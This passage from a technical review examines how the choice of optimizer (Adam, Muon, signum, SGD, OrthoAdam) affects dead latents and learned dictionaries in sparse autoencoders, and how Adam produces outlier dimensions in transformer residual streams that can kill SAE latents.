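The matrix on the right is the same for every latent, so two latents with the same averaged gradient take the same step, even if one has been silent for 1,000 steps and the other has fired throughout. Muon keeps no separate denominator that could shrink during the silence, so the jump disappears, though momentum still causes some drift. Rare features can still get larger steps, because the shared matrix enlarges steps in directions where few latents have had large gradients. Since Adam equalizes step sizes weight by weight and Muon does so across directions in activation space, the two could favor different rare features, but this derivation doesn't show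 how much the final dictionaries would differ.

EleutherAI's success with signum is harder to explain. After a latent fires, signum's averaged gradient shrinks but keeps its sign, so the weight moves by a full $\eta$ at every step until the latent fires again or, several hundred steps later, the average becomes too small for the computer to represent. This is far more stale movement than Adam produces. A version that takes the sign of each batch's gradient before averaging would move the weight by only about $1\eta$ per firing. Because the two versions treat rare latents in opposite ways, we can't count this success for or against the stale-momentum explanation without knowing which version EleutherAI used. The continued movement in the first version may even help by carrying some silent latents back to where they fire.

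### Remedies outside the optimizer

Most SAE developers keep Adam and deal with dead latents in some other way. Dead latents are a serious problem in large SAEs. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in an Anthropic SAE were alive.

The early remedy for dead latents was resampling. At set points in training, the developer gives them new weights, aimed at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, and clears Adam's running averages for those weights. This removes stale momentum but can make the first updates too large. Adam uses the step count to correct for averages that start at zero, so if the count isn't reset too, the cleared averages go uncorrected. Even a new latent that fires at every step would then move by up to $6.6\eta$ per step at first. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* describes a suitable precaution, which is to cut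 the learning rate to a tenth after each resampling and raise it back over 1,000 steps.

Auxiliary losses like Gao and colleagues' give dead latents a gradient, and a small coefficient keeps this loss from interfering with the main one. A dead latent gets its gradient only from the auxiliary loss, and Adam cancels constant factors in the gradient, so the latent moves at nearly full speed whatever the coefficient, as long as its gradients stay well above $\epsilon$. This fits Wang, Ge and colleagues' observation that their results depended little on the coefficient within a reasonable range. With SGD or Muon, a coefficient of 1/32 would make the dead latent's steps about 32 times smaller. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also scale the loss down when few latents are dead, but Adam would largely cancel this scaling too if it changes slowly.

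Anthropic's January 2025 recipe adds a different loss, a penalty on latents that don't fire, which pushes their inputs up toward the firing threshold. The penalty's coefficient is only 0.000003, but once a latent has gone long enough without firing, Adam's denominator shrinks to match the tiny gradient, and the latent moves toward the threshold at close to the full learning rate. The same shrinking denominator causes the harmful jump. The recipe also sets each latent's starting bias so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at first.

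A third approach is to prevent latents from dying. Tied initialization makes a latent fire on inputs that contain the direction it writes, so its first gradients are more likely to be useful. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead constrains the weights throughout training. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this cut the share of dead latents in ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents from about 20% to near zero, without resampling or an auxiliary loss.

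These remedies probably make the optimizer matter less for the number of dead latents. Anthropic stopped seeing a benefit from $\beta_1 = 0$ once the rest of its recipe had improved, and Wang, Ge and colleagues needed no special optimizer at 32,768 latents. But at a million latents the optimizer made a difference again. The auxiliary losses also work partly because of how Adam rescales gradients, so switching to another optimizer while keeping the old coefficients may lead to more dead latents for that reason alone. A fair comparison would require retuning those coefficients for each optimizer.

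### Storing the running averages with fewer bits

Adam's two averages take up twice as much memory as the weights at the same precision, so storing them in fewer bits saves memory. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared eleven ways of making this and related savings on SAEs with 32,768 latents. Storing the weights in 16 bits did almost no harm. Storing the optimizer's averages in 8 bits made the error on sequence-start tokens of Gemma-2-2B 23 times worse than at full precision, and one 8-bit format made it 66 times worse. The SAEs were not trained on these tokens, which have activation vectors about 14 times longer than usual.

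On a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks, the 8-bit SAEs scored within the range of full-precision runs with different seeds. Checking only average performance would therefore have made the change look harmless.

Rounding is a likely cause. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v$ should shrink by 0.1% at each step when there is no gradient, but neighboring 8-bit values are usually further apart than that. Rounding to the nearest value can therefore leave $v$ unchanged, so it stays too large. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is right on average, cut the penalty from 23 times to about 2 times.

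Storing the optimizer's averages in 8 bits also made JumpReLU SAEs less sparse. With the same data and sparsity coefficient, 17 latents fired per token at full precision and 70 with 8-bit averages. The 8-bit optimizer made the updates to the learned thresholds about 13 times smaller, so the thresholds hardly rose. Keeping full-precision averages for the thresholds alone restored most of the sparsity in a shorter test with one seed. Sparsity affects which features an SAE mixes together, so changing how the optimizer stores its averages could change the dictionary even though the update formula is the same.

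### How many latents survive, and what they represent

Almost all of this evidence is about how many latents stay alive, not which features they represent. Keeping more latents alive changes the dictionary in much the same way as training a wider SAE would.

Latents that stay alive also aren't necessarily useful. At the largest sizes that Wang, Ge and colleagues tried, the auxiliary loss left fewer dead latents than subspace initialization with Adam but gave higher reconstruction error. They conclude that the revived latents contributed little. In a blind rating, 30 of 50 latents from standard SAEs and 31 of 50 from SAEs with subspace initialization had a clear meaning with at most two exceptions, so the extra latents that subspace initialization kept alive were evidently no less interpretable overall. The rating compared initializations under one optimizer and didn't test whether the two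 kinds of SAE had learned the same features.

The true features are known in synthetic data, so researchers can measure how well latents match them as well as how many latents survive. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports tests with 4,096 latents and 16,384 true features. In two of three seeds, one method trained with Adam had no dead latents and scored about 0.70 on average for how well its latents matched the true features. In the third seed, it had 291 dead latents and scored 0.58. If those 291 had scored zero and the rest had matched as well as in the other seeds, the average would have been about 0.65, so the surviving latents were probably worse too.

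The same work tests natural-gradient training, which rescales each update according to how much it changes the model's predictions. After 1,000 updates, the best version matched the true features, including rare ones, better than versions with ordinary gradients did after 100,000. It used the natural gradient both to compute the latents' firing strengths and to update the weights, so the update rule may explain only part of the improvement.

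For real language models, one could compare an Adam run with a SparseAdam run and match only the living latents. If the living latents overlap clearly less than they do between two Adam runs, the optimizer has probably changed what the latents represent and not only how many survive.

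## Sparse autoencoders trained with different optimizers

No published study seems to have trained SAEs with different optimizers on the same activation vectors and measured how much their dictionaries overlap. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes comparisons of latents across seeds, dictionary sizes, layers and models, but researchers rarely vary the optimizer. In *Training SAEs*, a practical guide last updated in November 2025, Stevens writes that "basically everyone uses Adam."

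The closest evidence comes from an unusual image encoder trained with SGD and Adam, an SAE-like model trained with Muon, and dictionaries learned without gradient descent. In all three cases, the researchers compared the methods' performance but not the features they found.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Every run should use the same activation vectors with the same preprocessing, because the vectors' scale affects some optimizers more than others. Doubling the length of every vector makes the gradients of the encoder and decoder weights four times as large, which makes SGD's steps four times as long but doesn't change the length of Adam's or Muon's steps.

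Every run should also have its own seed, because shared starting weights can make dictionaries look alike. The recipe for drawing the starting weights and ordering the data must stay the same, because if it changes along with the optimizer, it's impossible to tell which of them changed the dictionary. Stevens describes one recipe that starts each encoder row as a blend of a random data point and a random vector.

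A shared learning rate would make the comparison unfair, because the same rate produces different step lengths in different optimizers. For an encoder with 32,768 latents and 768 inputs, Muon's step has 768 singular values equal to 1, so its squared entries sum to 768 and a typical entry has size $1/\sqrt{32{,}768}$, or about 0.0055. Signum's entries are all 1 or −1. At the same $\eta$, Muon would therefore move the weights about 181 times more slowly than signum, unless the software rescales its steps. Muon's latents could still be near their random starting directions when signum's had finished training, and low overlap between the two sets would then not show that Muon favors different features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), which compares SGD, Adam and Muon on small image classifiers, tuned the rate for each optimizer separately. In its Muon runs, the rate was 80 times higher for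 the weights trained by Muon than for those trained by Adam.

The tuned learning rate should be the one with the lowest reconstruction error on held-out vectors. Choosing it by overlap would bias the result, because overlap is what the experiment measures. Weight decay should be off for every optimizer, since it acts like an extra penalty. Gradient clipping also affects the optimizers differently. Stevens clips gradients to a maximum length of 1, which shortens SGD's steps whenever the gradient is longer than that, but Adam and Muon largely cancel the change if the gradient's length is steady.

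TopK fixes how many latents fire per token, so it suits optimizer comparisons better than an L1 penalty or learned thresholds. With the other two methods, changing the optimizer can change the sparsity, which can then change how much the autoencoders' features overlap with each other.

Which optimizer performs better can depend on when training stops. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) reports that Muon quickly passed 90% accuracy on a small digit classifier, but Adam later overtook it. Researchers can guard against this by comparing dictionaries at equal reconstruction error as well as at the end of training.

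Sparse autoencoders with the same reconstruction error can learn different dictionaries. Naihin and Stambler (2026, *Size Doesn't Matter*) changed the encoder so that firing strengths depended less on the length of the activation vector. At matched reconstruction error, its features aligned with human-recognizable concepts far more often than those of a standard encoder.

The number of living latents is the hardest thing to equalize. If researchers retune the auxiliary loss for each optimizer, the runs no longer minimize the same objective, which violates the first condition of Ghosh and colleagues' theorem. It may be better to avoid the auxiliary loss by initializing every latent inside the region where the data lie, as Wang, Ge and colleagues did.

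### SGD and Adam without a decoder

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*. The model has an encoder but no decoder, and it never reconstructs its input. Given an image $x$ of a handwritten digit, it computes 64 numbers $d = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$. Each $d_j$ is a distance between the image and one component, so a low value means a good match. Training minimizes

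$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_j e^{-d_j} \;-\; \sum_j \log \mathrm{Var}(d_j) \;+\; \lVert \mathrm{Corr}(d) - I \rVert_F^2$$

The first term is low when at least one component is close to the image. Its gradient with respect to $d_j$ is $e^{-d_j}/\sum_k e^{-d_k}$, the share of the image assigned to component $j$, so the components compete for images much as clusters do. The second term rewards each component for varying from image to image, and the third penalizes components for being correlated. Many of the learned encoder rows look like whole digits.

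Oursland had habitually used Adam and was curious to try SGD. Each optimizer was tested at four learning rates, with three seeds per rate, for a total of 24 runs of 100 passes through the MNIST digits. To judge the features, Oursland froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to identify the digit from the encoder's 64 outputs.

| Learning rate | SGD, final loss | SGD, probe accuracy | Adam, final loss | Adam, probe accuracy |
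|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −520 | 92.2% | −745 | 92.9% |
| 0.001 | −676 | 92.6% | −999 | 93.5% |
| 0.01 | −795 | 93.6% | −1,215 | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | −967 | 93.5% | −1,420 | 93.1% |

At the highest learning rate, Adam's loss was nearly 50% lower than SGD's, but its features were no better. SGD's accuracy stayed between 92.2% and 93.6% across a 1,000-fold range of learning rates. Oursland suggests that competition between components already balances their gradients, leaving little for Adam's rescaling to correct. He leaves open what Adam gains by lowering the loss further.

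Larger weights may explain why the loss and the probe accuracy did not move together. Multiplying every weight and bias by $c$ multiplies every distance by $c$ and leaves the correlations unchanged. Each log-variance rises by $2\ln c$, so the 64 components together lower the loss by $128 \ln c$. The first term changes by at most $\ln 64$, or about 4, as long as some component is at distance zero from each image. Doubling all the weights therefore lowers the loss by about 89 without changing any feature's direction, and weights 34 times larger would account for the whole gap of 453 between the optimizers at the highest rate. Adam is well suited to growing weights this way because its steps stay the same length as the gradients shrink, whereas SGD's steps shrink with them. Confirming this explanation would require measuring the weights.

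Similar probe accuracy doesn't show that the two optimizers found the same features. A classifier trained on the raw pixels already scores about 92%, and all 24 runs score only slightly higher. The probe also reads all 64 outputs at once, and two different sets of features can carry the same information about the digit. Oursland didn't match the components of SGD runs with those of Adam runs.

The objective also removes the situations where the optimizer is known to matter for SAEs. About 17 of the 64 components are active on each image, so each fires about 34 times in a batch of 128, and there are no rare latents for Adam to treat differently. No components die, because one that stopped varying would make the loss infinite. A standard SAE can have both rare and dead latents. Its decoder directions also usually have a fixed length, which removes most of the freedom in scale that Adam seems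 to have used here. Oursland trained a standard SAE for another comparison, but only with Adam.

### Muon and bilinear autoencoders

An ordinary SAE latent responds to the projection of the activation vector $x$ onto one direction. A bilinear autoencoder's latents respond to products of such projections, such as the square of one, and the autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates, $xx^\top$, instead of $x$. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* reports up to fivefold faster convergence with Muon, but only in one sentence describing the setup. It gives no loss curves for the two optimizers and doesn't compare the features found. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), also reports that Muon clearly outperformed Adam, but warns that they tried few alternative settings.

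Most of their autoencoders train on only about 8 million tokens, so a fivefold difference in speed could easily be mistaken for a difference in features.

They compared features across sparsity penalties but used Muon throughout. Individual latents agreed by only 15% to 50%, but the subspaces the autoencoders captured agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity levels. The same could be true of autoencoders trained with different optimizers, so reporting only latent-by-latent overlap might exaggerate how much they disagree.

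### Dictionaries learned without gradients

Classical dictionary learning is a more radical change of optimizer because it takes no gradient steps. The K-SVD algorithm, which has no learning rate or running averages, alternates between finding sparse codes and improving the dictionary. It finds the codes by matching pursuit, as Matching Pursuit SAEs do, and then updates the dictionary one direction at a time. For each direction, it collects the vectors that use it, subtracts what the other directions contribute, and replaces the direction with the leading singular vector of what remains.

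*DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) made this fast enough for language models by updating many directions in parallel and processing the data in batches. Learning 4,096 directions from 2.6 million Gemma-2-2B activation vectors took about 8 minutes, whereas the original algorithm would have taken more than 30 days.

The result beat standard ReLU SAEs and was competitive with newer SAE types on all but one of the six benchmark measures they used. The exception was automated interpretability, which tests how well a written explanation of a latent predicts when it fires. Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods score alike because both are close to the best achievable performance.

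If so, Adam isn't limiting SAEs much, but the two methods could still have found different features. Benchmark scores are too coarse to show whether they did. In chanind-goodfire's experiments, twelve SAEs spanning a 16-fold range in size, from 32,768 to 524,288 latents, all scored between 0.775 and 0.792 on a probing benchmark.

Some results suggest that the dictionaries differ. With 4,096 directions on Gemma-2-2B, DB-KSVD produced many directions that were nearly parallel to another in the same dictionary, including some almost identical pairs, while the SAEs produced fewer. This difference mostly disappeared with 16,384 directions. On the image model DINOv2-B, the researchers used matching pursuit to compute the codes for both dictionaries, so the encoder cannot explain the differences between them. At 32 active latents, DB-KSVD's dictionary explained more variance (81.7% against 79.4%),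 but the SAE's best single latent for an image class identified that class more accurately (93.2% against 89.3%).

These differences can't all be attributed to the optimizer. DB-KSVD allows negative firing strengths, and about half of its values were negative, compared with about 5% for the SAEs. The near-parallel directions may come from the encoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE with a matching-pursuit encoder whose dictionary can also contain closely aligned directions, because the encoder avoids using two such directions for the same vector. Matching DB-KSVD's directions one by one with those of an Adam-trained SAE with this encoder would come much closer to isolating the effect of the update rule.

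### The missing experiment

The seed study in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* is a good template for comparing optimizers. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained each of several SAE types with different seeds, using the same recipe throughout, then paired up the latents one to one and compared their directions and firing patterns. For ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But of the latents that fired on a token in at least one of two SAEs, only about 40% fired in both.

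Two sparse autoencoders with identical dictionaries can have different firing patterns. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.4, 1.4) equals both 1.4 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) + (0.6, 0.8). Each sum uses two latents and reconstructs the vector perfectly. The encoder determines which pair fires, and the optimizer trains the encoder as well as the dictionary, so an optimizer study should measure overlap in both dictionary directions and firing patterns.

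Nelson and colleagues found that the stability of their SAEs depended heavily on the training recipe, and they suspect that optimization causes most of the remaining variation. When they gave one SAE type a more powerful encoder, its reconstruction error on Pythia-160M fell from 0.179 to 0.148, but the average similarity of its paired directions also fell, from 0.86 to 0.80. They kept the recipe fixed throughout, so they didn't test whether another optimizer would help.

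An optimizer study could reuse their setup of TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k = 40$, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M with 512 million tokens. After tuning the learning rates, it would train four SAEs with each of three optimizers (SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon), using a different seed for every SAE. The Adam and Muon SAEs would form six Adam pairs, six Muon pairs and 16 mixed pairs. The main result would be the difference in average overlap between mixed and same-optimizer pairs. Shuffling the optimizer labels would show how likely a difference that large is to arise by chance.

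A second set of runs would use randomly rotated activation vectors, with the starting weights rotated to match and the final dictionaries rotated back. For SGD and Muon, each rotated run should reproduce its original apart from rounding errors, provided $b_{\text{pre}}$ stays fixed at the mean of the data, so these runs would test the code. For Adam, the researchers would compare rotated runs with original runs that used different seeds. If these overlap as little as Adam and Muon runs do, Adam's dependence on the coordinates could explain the gap between Adam and Muon. If they overlap as much as two ordinary Adam runs, something else must cause the gap, perhaps how Adam treats rare latents.

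A few runs could also start with Muon and switch to Adam partway. In the digit classifier mentioned above, switching after 40 steps led to a lower training loss than using Adam throughout. In an SAE, switching would show whether the early steps determine which features the dictionary contains.

Overlap doesn't show which optimizer recovers the true features better, so the study also needs synthetic data with known features. Nelson and colleagues generated noise-free 768-dimensional vectors from 4,096 random directions. Ordinary TopK SAEs trained on them with different seeds had an average similarity of only 0.61. A version that allowed negative firing strengths and had the more powerful encoder reached 0.999. Training can therefore find essentially the same dictionary every time on this problem, and an optimizer that fails to do so is searching poorly. SynthSAEBench would test a harder case,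 in which the SAE has too few latents for all the features and different optimizers might keep different ones.

The experiment would need a modest amount of compute. Nelson and colleagues trained one TopK SAE on Pythia-160M in about four hours. Twelve original runs, twelve rotated runs and five trial learning rates for each of the three optimizers make 39 runs, which would take about six and a half days one after another.

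### Reading the result: an invented example

In a made-up example, suppose that 60% of latents match between two Adam runs, and 60% between two Muon runs. If 58% match between an Adam run and a Muon run, the optimizer makes little difference, and the two-point gap may just be noise, since individual Adam pairs could easily range from 57% to 63%. If only 35% match, differences in seed alone are unlikely to explain the 25-point gap.

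A simple model shows what such gaps mean. Suppose that feature $i$ appears in an Adam run with probability $p_i$ and in a Muon run with probability $q_i$, independently each time. Two Adam runs then share $\sum_i p_i^2$ features on average, two Muon runs share $\sum_i q_i^2$, and an Adam run and a Muon run share $\sum_i p_i q_i$. The average of the two same-optimizer figures exceeds the mixed figure by

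$$\tfrac12\Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i q_i^2\Big) - \sum_i p_i q_i = \tfrac12 \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

The gap is zero only if every feature is equally likely under both optimizers. With 4,096 latents, a gap of two percentage points is about 82 features. Adam and Muon might each always find 82 features that the other never finds. So even with an overlap of 58%, a few features could depend entirely on the optimizer.

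A gap of 25 points is 1,024 features, or a quarter of each dictionary. These could all be features that only one optimizer finds. But the percentages would be almost the same if there were 8,192 possible features, with half appearing in 75% of Adam runs and 25% of Muon runs, and the other half the reverse. Both optimizers could then find every feature, but with different odds. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to count how often each latent reappears under each optimizer, which takes more than four runs.

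Dead latents could also produce the 35% overlap. Suppose all 4,096 latents are alive in the Muon runs but only 2,500 are alive in the Adam runs, and the 60% for Adam pairs was calculated from living latents only. An overlap of 35% of 4,096 is about 1,430 shared latents, or 57% of the Adam run's living latents. This is close to 60%, so nearly all of the apparent difference in features would come from how many latents survived.

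## How Adam singles out coordinates in a model, and what that does to sparse autoencoders

The language model's own optimizer can also affect an SAE, and Adam is the best-studied case. In transformers trained with Adam, a few coordinates of the residual stream take very large values, and transformers trained with SGD mostly lack these outliers. Separately, a large constant offset in the activation vectors can leave nearly all of an SAE's latents dead before training starts. The outliers don't show that Adam causes dead latents, because an offset kills latents through its size, whichever coordinates it occupies, and there is little evidence that Adam makes the offset larger.

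### Why the residual stream should have no special axes

Each layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by one weight matrix and writes to it through another. As Jackson pointed out, we could rotate the stream's coordinates, adjust all these matrices to match, and get the same outputs. The architecture therefore does almost nothing to favor individual coordinates over other directions. If feature directions are random, a feature of strength 20 in a stream with 1,280 coordinates changes each coordinate by only about $20/\sqrt{1280} \approx 0.56$.

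Tim Dettmers, however, reported that certain coordinates in large trained transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. These coordinates are called outlier dimensions. A model that treats its coordinate axes differently from other directions in this way has a privileged basis.

At Anthropic, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause. In their model, which had 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded an absolute value of 6 somewhere in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. Since any such threshold is arbitrary, they also measured the kurtosis of each activation vector, treating its $d$ coordinates as samples from one distribution:

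$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2\Big)^2}$$

Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few large values because it uses fourth powers. For Gaussian samples it is 3. The coordinates of a random direction in many dimensions look like Gaussian samples, and so do those of a sum of many such directions, so the kurtosis should be about 3 in a model without special axes. If one of 1,280 Gaussian coordinates of typical size 1 is replaced with 20, the kurtosis rises to about 74. Rotating that vector at random spreads the 20 over all the coordinates and brings the kurtosis back to about 3.

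Elhage and colleagues found kurtosis far above 3 in their model's activation vectors, and almost exactly 3 after applying a fixed random rotation to them. High kurtosis is evidence of a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the features could happen to be Gaussian along each axis.

### Ruling out layer normalization and rounding

Layer normalization doesn't seem to cause the outliers, even though it is the one step in a standard transformer that treats the residual stream's coordinates individually. It subtracts their average and multiplies each by its own learned scale. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has a single learned scale and subtracts nothing, so it works the same way however the coordinates are rotated. The model trained equally well, and its outliers were, if anything, slightly more extreme.

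Another proposed explanation was rounding error. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping its largest features in their own coordinates. If so, rotating the coordinates of a trained model should damage it. The damage was tiny, much smaller than the difference between two random seeds.

To check whether rounding mattered during training instead, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the residual stream and reversed it when it wrote. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models reached the same loss as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

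In the model with one shared rotation, however, the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates, which the layers use for their computations and weights. With separate rotations, only small traces of them remained, mostly in early layers. Outliers therefore appear in the coordinates used for the weights, and they become large only when many layers use the same coordinates.

This is what we would expect if Adam were the cause, because Adam rescales the gradient separately for each stored weight. Elhage and colleagues attributed it to Adam only tentatively. They had ruled out the other causes they could think of, but they hadn't trained a model with a different optimizer.

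### Replacing Adam

Two other researchers later ran this test on a language model with 12 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, climbed above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 when they used SGD with momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss, which is why they used such a small model. They trained both models to the same loss, so the SGD model's lack of outliers can't be a sign that it had learned less.

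*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found the same contrast in a larger model with 130 million parameters and the GPT-2 architecture, trained on web text. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. The SGD runs lasted eight times longer than the others.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
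| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The OrthoAdam row is the most informative. OrthoAdam multiplies each weight matrix's gradient by a fixed random rotation, runs ordinary Adam in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back. It therefore adapts its step sizes as Adam does, but not along the axes in which the weights are stored. It trained about as well as Adam and produced no outliers, so the outliers come from adapting step sizes along those axes, not from adaptive step sizes in general.

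All five of these runs used two changes to the architecture, and the result is weaker without them. One was a normalization layer with a single scale, like the one Elhage and colleagues had tried. When Kaul and colleagues restored a separate scale for each coordinate, the kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose from 3 to 381. Per-coordinate scales aren't necessary for outliers, which appear under Adam without them, but they can produce outliers even when the optimizer doesn't favor the model's coordinates.

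The other change was to softmax, the function that turns an attention head's raw scores into weights. Ordinary softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to attend to something, and it usually picks the first token. The modified version lets a head attend to nothing. Longer runs of the 130-million-parameter model measured the first token separately:

| Training | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
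|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 515 | 142 |
| Adam, modified softmax | 175 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 446 | 20 |
| OrthoAdam, modified softmax | 10 | 7 |

For tokens after the first, changing the optimizer removed most of the kurtosis, while changing the softmax had no effect. For the first token, both changes were necessary. Researchers often leave the first token out of SAE training data, which would remove the outliers that softmax helps to cause but keep those due to Adam.

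### Does Adam need the axes?

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) measured how much Adam benefits from the axes of the weight space by running it in rotated versions of that space. Randomly rotating all the weights together slowed Adam by 16% on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% on a small vision transformer, but had little effect on ResNet-50, an image classifier without attention. The rotations made Adam's running estimates of gradient size more even across coordinates, which left less variation for Adam to adapt to.

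Narrower rotations did less harm. Rotating each layer's weights separately did less harm than mixing weights from different layers. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same output neuron did no harm, and GPT-2 even improved slightly. In a matrix that reads from the residual stream, each neuron has one incoming weight per residual coordinate, so under this rotation Adam's coordinates no longer line up with the stream's axes. A rotation chosen to fit the gradient, using its singular value decomposition, sped up training noticeably.

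Maes and colleagues didn't measure outliers. But their results agree with those of Elhage's and Kaul's groups in that Adam's speed depends on how its coordinates group the weights, while the special axes of the residual stream look like a side effect that training doesn't need.

### Rotated optimizers, Muon and other causes

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, tested SOAP, an optimizer that runs AdamW in coordinates taken from the gradient's own structure and updates them as training goes on. Their version of kurtosis first computes each coordinate's typical size over many tokens and then compares the coordinates. It ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to $d$, when one coordinate dominates, so the values can't be compared with those above. They trained 125-million-parameter models with three designs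 of transformer block, using the same learning rate for both optimizers:

| Transformer block | Kurtosis with AdamW | Kurtosis with SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with layer normalization | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 |
| "Outlier Protected", without normalization layers | 12.0 | 1.2 |

SOAP lowered the kurtosis in every block, and the models trained with it also predicted text slightly better. The type of block mattered about as much as the optimizer. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, standard blocks reached an average kurtosis of over 600, while Outlier Protected blocks stayed below 10 at a similar loss. Lowering the learning rate also reduced outliers, as did raising $\epsilon$, which makes Adam less adaptive. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization layers and optimizers that rescale each weight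 separately.

Muon doesn't depend on the axes either, so it should help too, but the evidence for it is weaker. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined Muon with single-scale normalization and a learned matrix that spreads the embeddings over all coordinates. They report an excess kurtosis of 0.04 for their 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, and values of up to 1,818.56 for standard models. Kaul and colleagues' results suggest that the normalization change was essential, so the gap can't be attributed to Muon alone. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Muon and Adam more directly, but only for fine-tuning with small added matrices. Activation kurtosis was slightly lower with Muon on four benchmarks. A short fine-tuning run probably can't undo outliers that the model acquired in pretraining.

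Two further studies show that outliers depend on more than the optimizer. *μnit Scaling* (2025) introduces a way to scale a model's weights and activations for training in 8-bit precision. It reports outliers in the inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks of standard models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, but none in models that use the new scaling. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo, Pai and colleagues studied the huge activation vectors that transformers produce for the first token. They reproduced these vectors in transformers with one to three layers on the artificial task of continuing a random character sequence and copying the previous character after certain triggers. Replacing Adam with SGD removed the huge vectors, but so did replacing softmax with ReLU in the attention heads.

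### How an offset kills latents before training

A few large coordinates harm an SAE only when they are large on every token, because all activation vectors then share a big constant component. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain how this shared component kills latents. They trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules.

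Suppose one coordinate is about 1,000 on every token and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A new latent gets a random encoder row of length 1. If its weight on the large coordinate is 0.01, that coordinate adds 10 to the latent's input on every token. The other coordinates together add an amount that varies with a standard deviation of about 1, so the latent fires on every token. If the weight is −0.01, the large coordinate subtracts 10, and no realistic token makes the latent fire. Whether a latent fires depends on the text only if its weight on the large coordinate is much closer to zero than 0.01.

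In general, let $\mu$ be the average activation vector, $\sigma$ the list of each coordinate's standard deviation, and $w$ a latent's encoder row. With the SAE's biases starting at zero, the latent's input splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = \underbrace{w \cdot \mu}_{\text{same for every token}} + \underbrace{w \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{varies with the token}}$$

Over random choices of $w$, the constant part is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The varying part has a typical size of $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Among 100,000 tokens, the largest value of a Gaussian variable is about 4.26 standard deviations above its mean, so a latent never gets a positive input if its constant part is below $-4.26\,\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The share of such latents is

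$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a value. The number of dimensions cancels out.

In a TopK SAE, a latent also has to be among the $k$ largest on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, the same latents, those that point most nearly along $\mu$, win on almost every token. The bar is then the constant part of the $k$-th best latent. With 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, that is 2.42 standard deviations above the average, so the share that never fires is about $\Phi(2.42 - 4.26/\gamma)$. These formulas give the following values:

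| $\gamma$ | Input never positive | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

The last column includes latents whose input is never positive. Its formula is accurate only for $\gamma$ above about 3, which excludes GPT-2, whose $\gamma$ is below 1. AlphaFold3's $\gamma$ is about 15, and 98% of its SAE latents were in fact dead at initialization.

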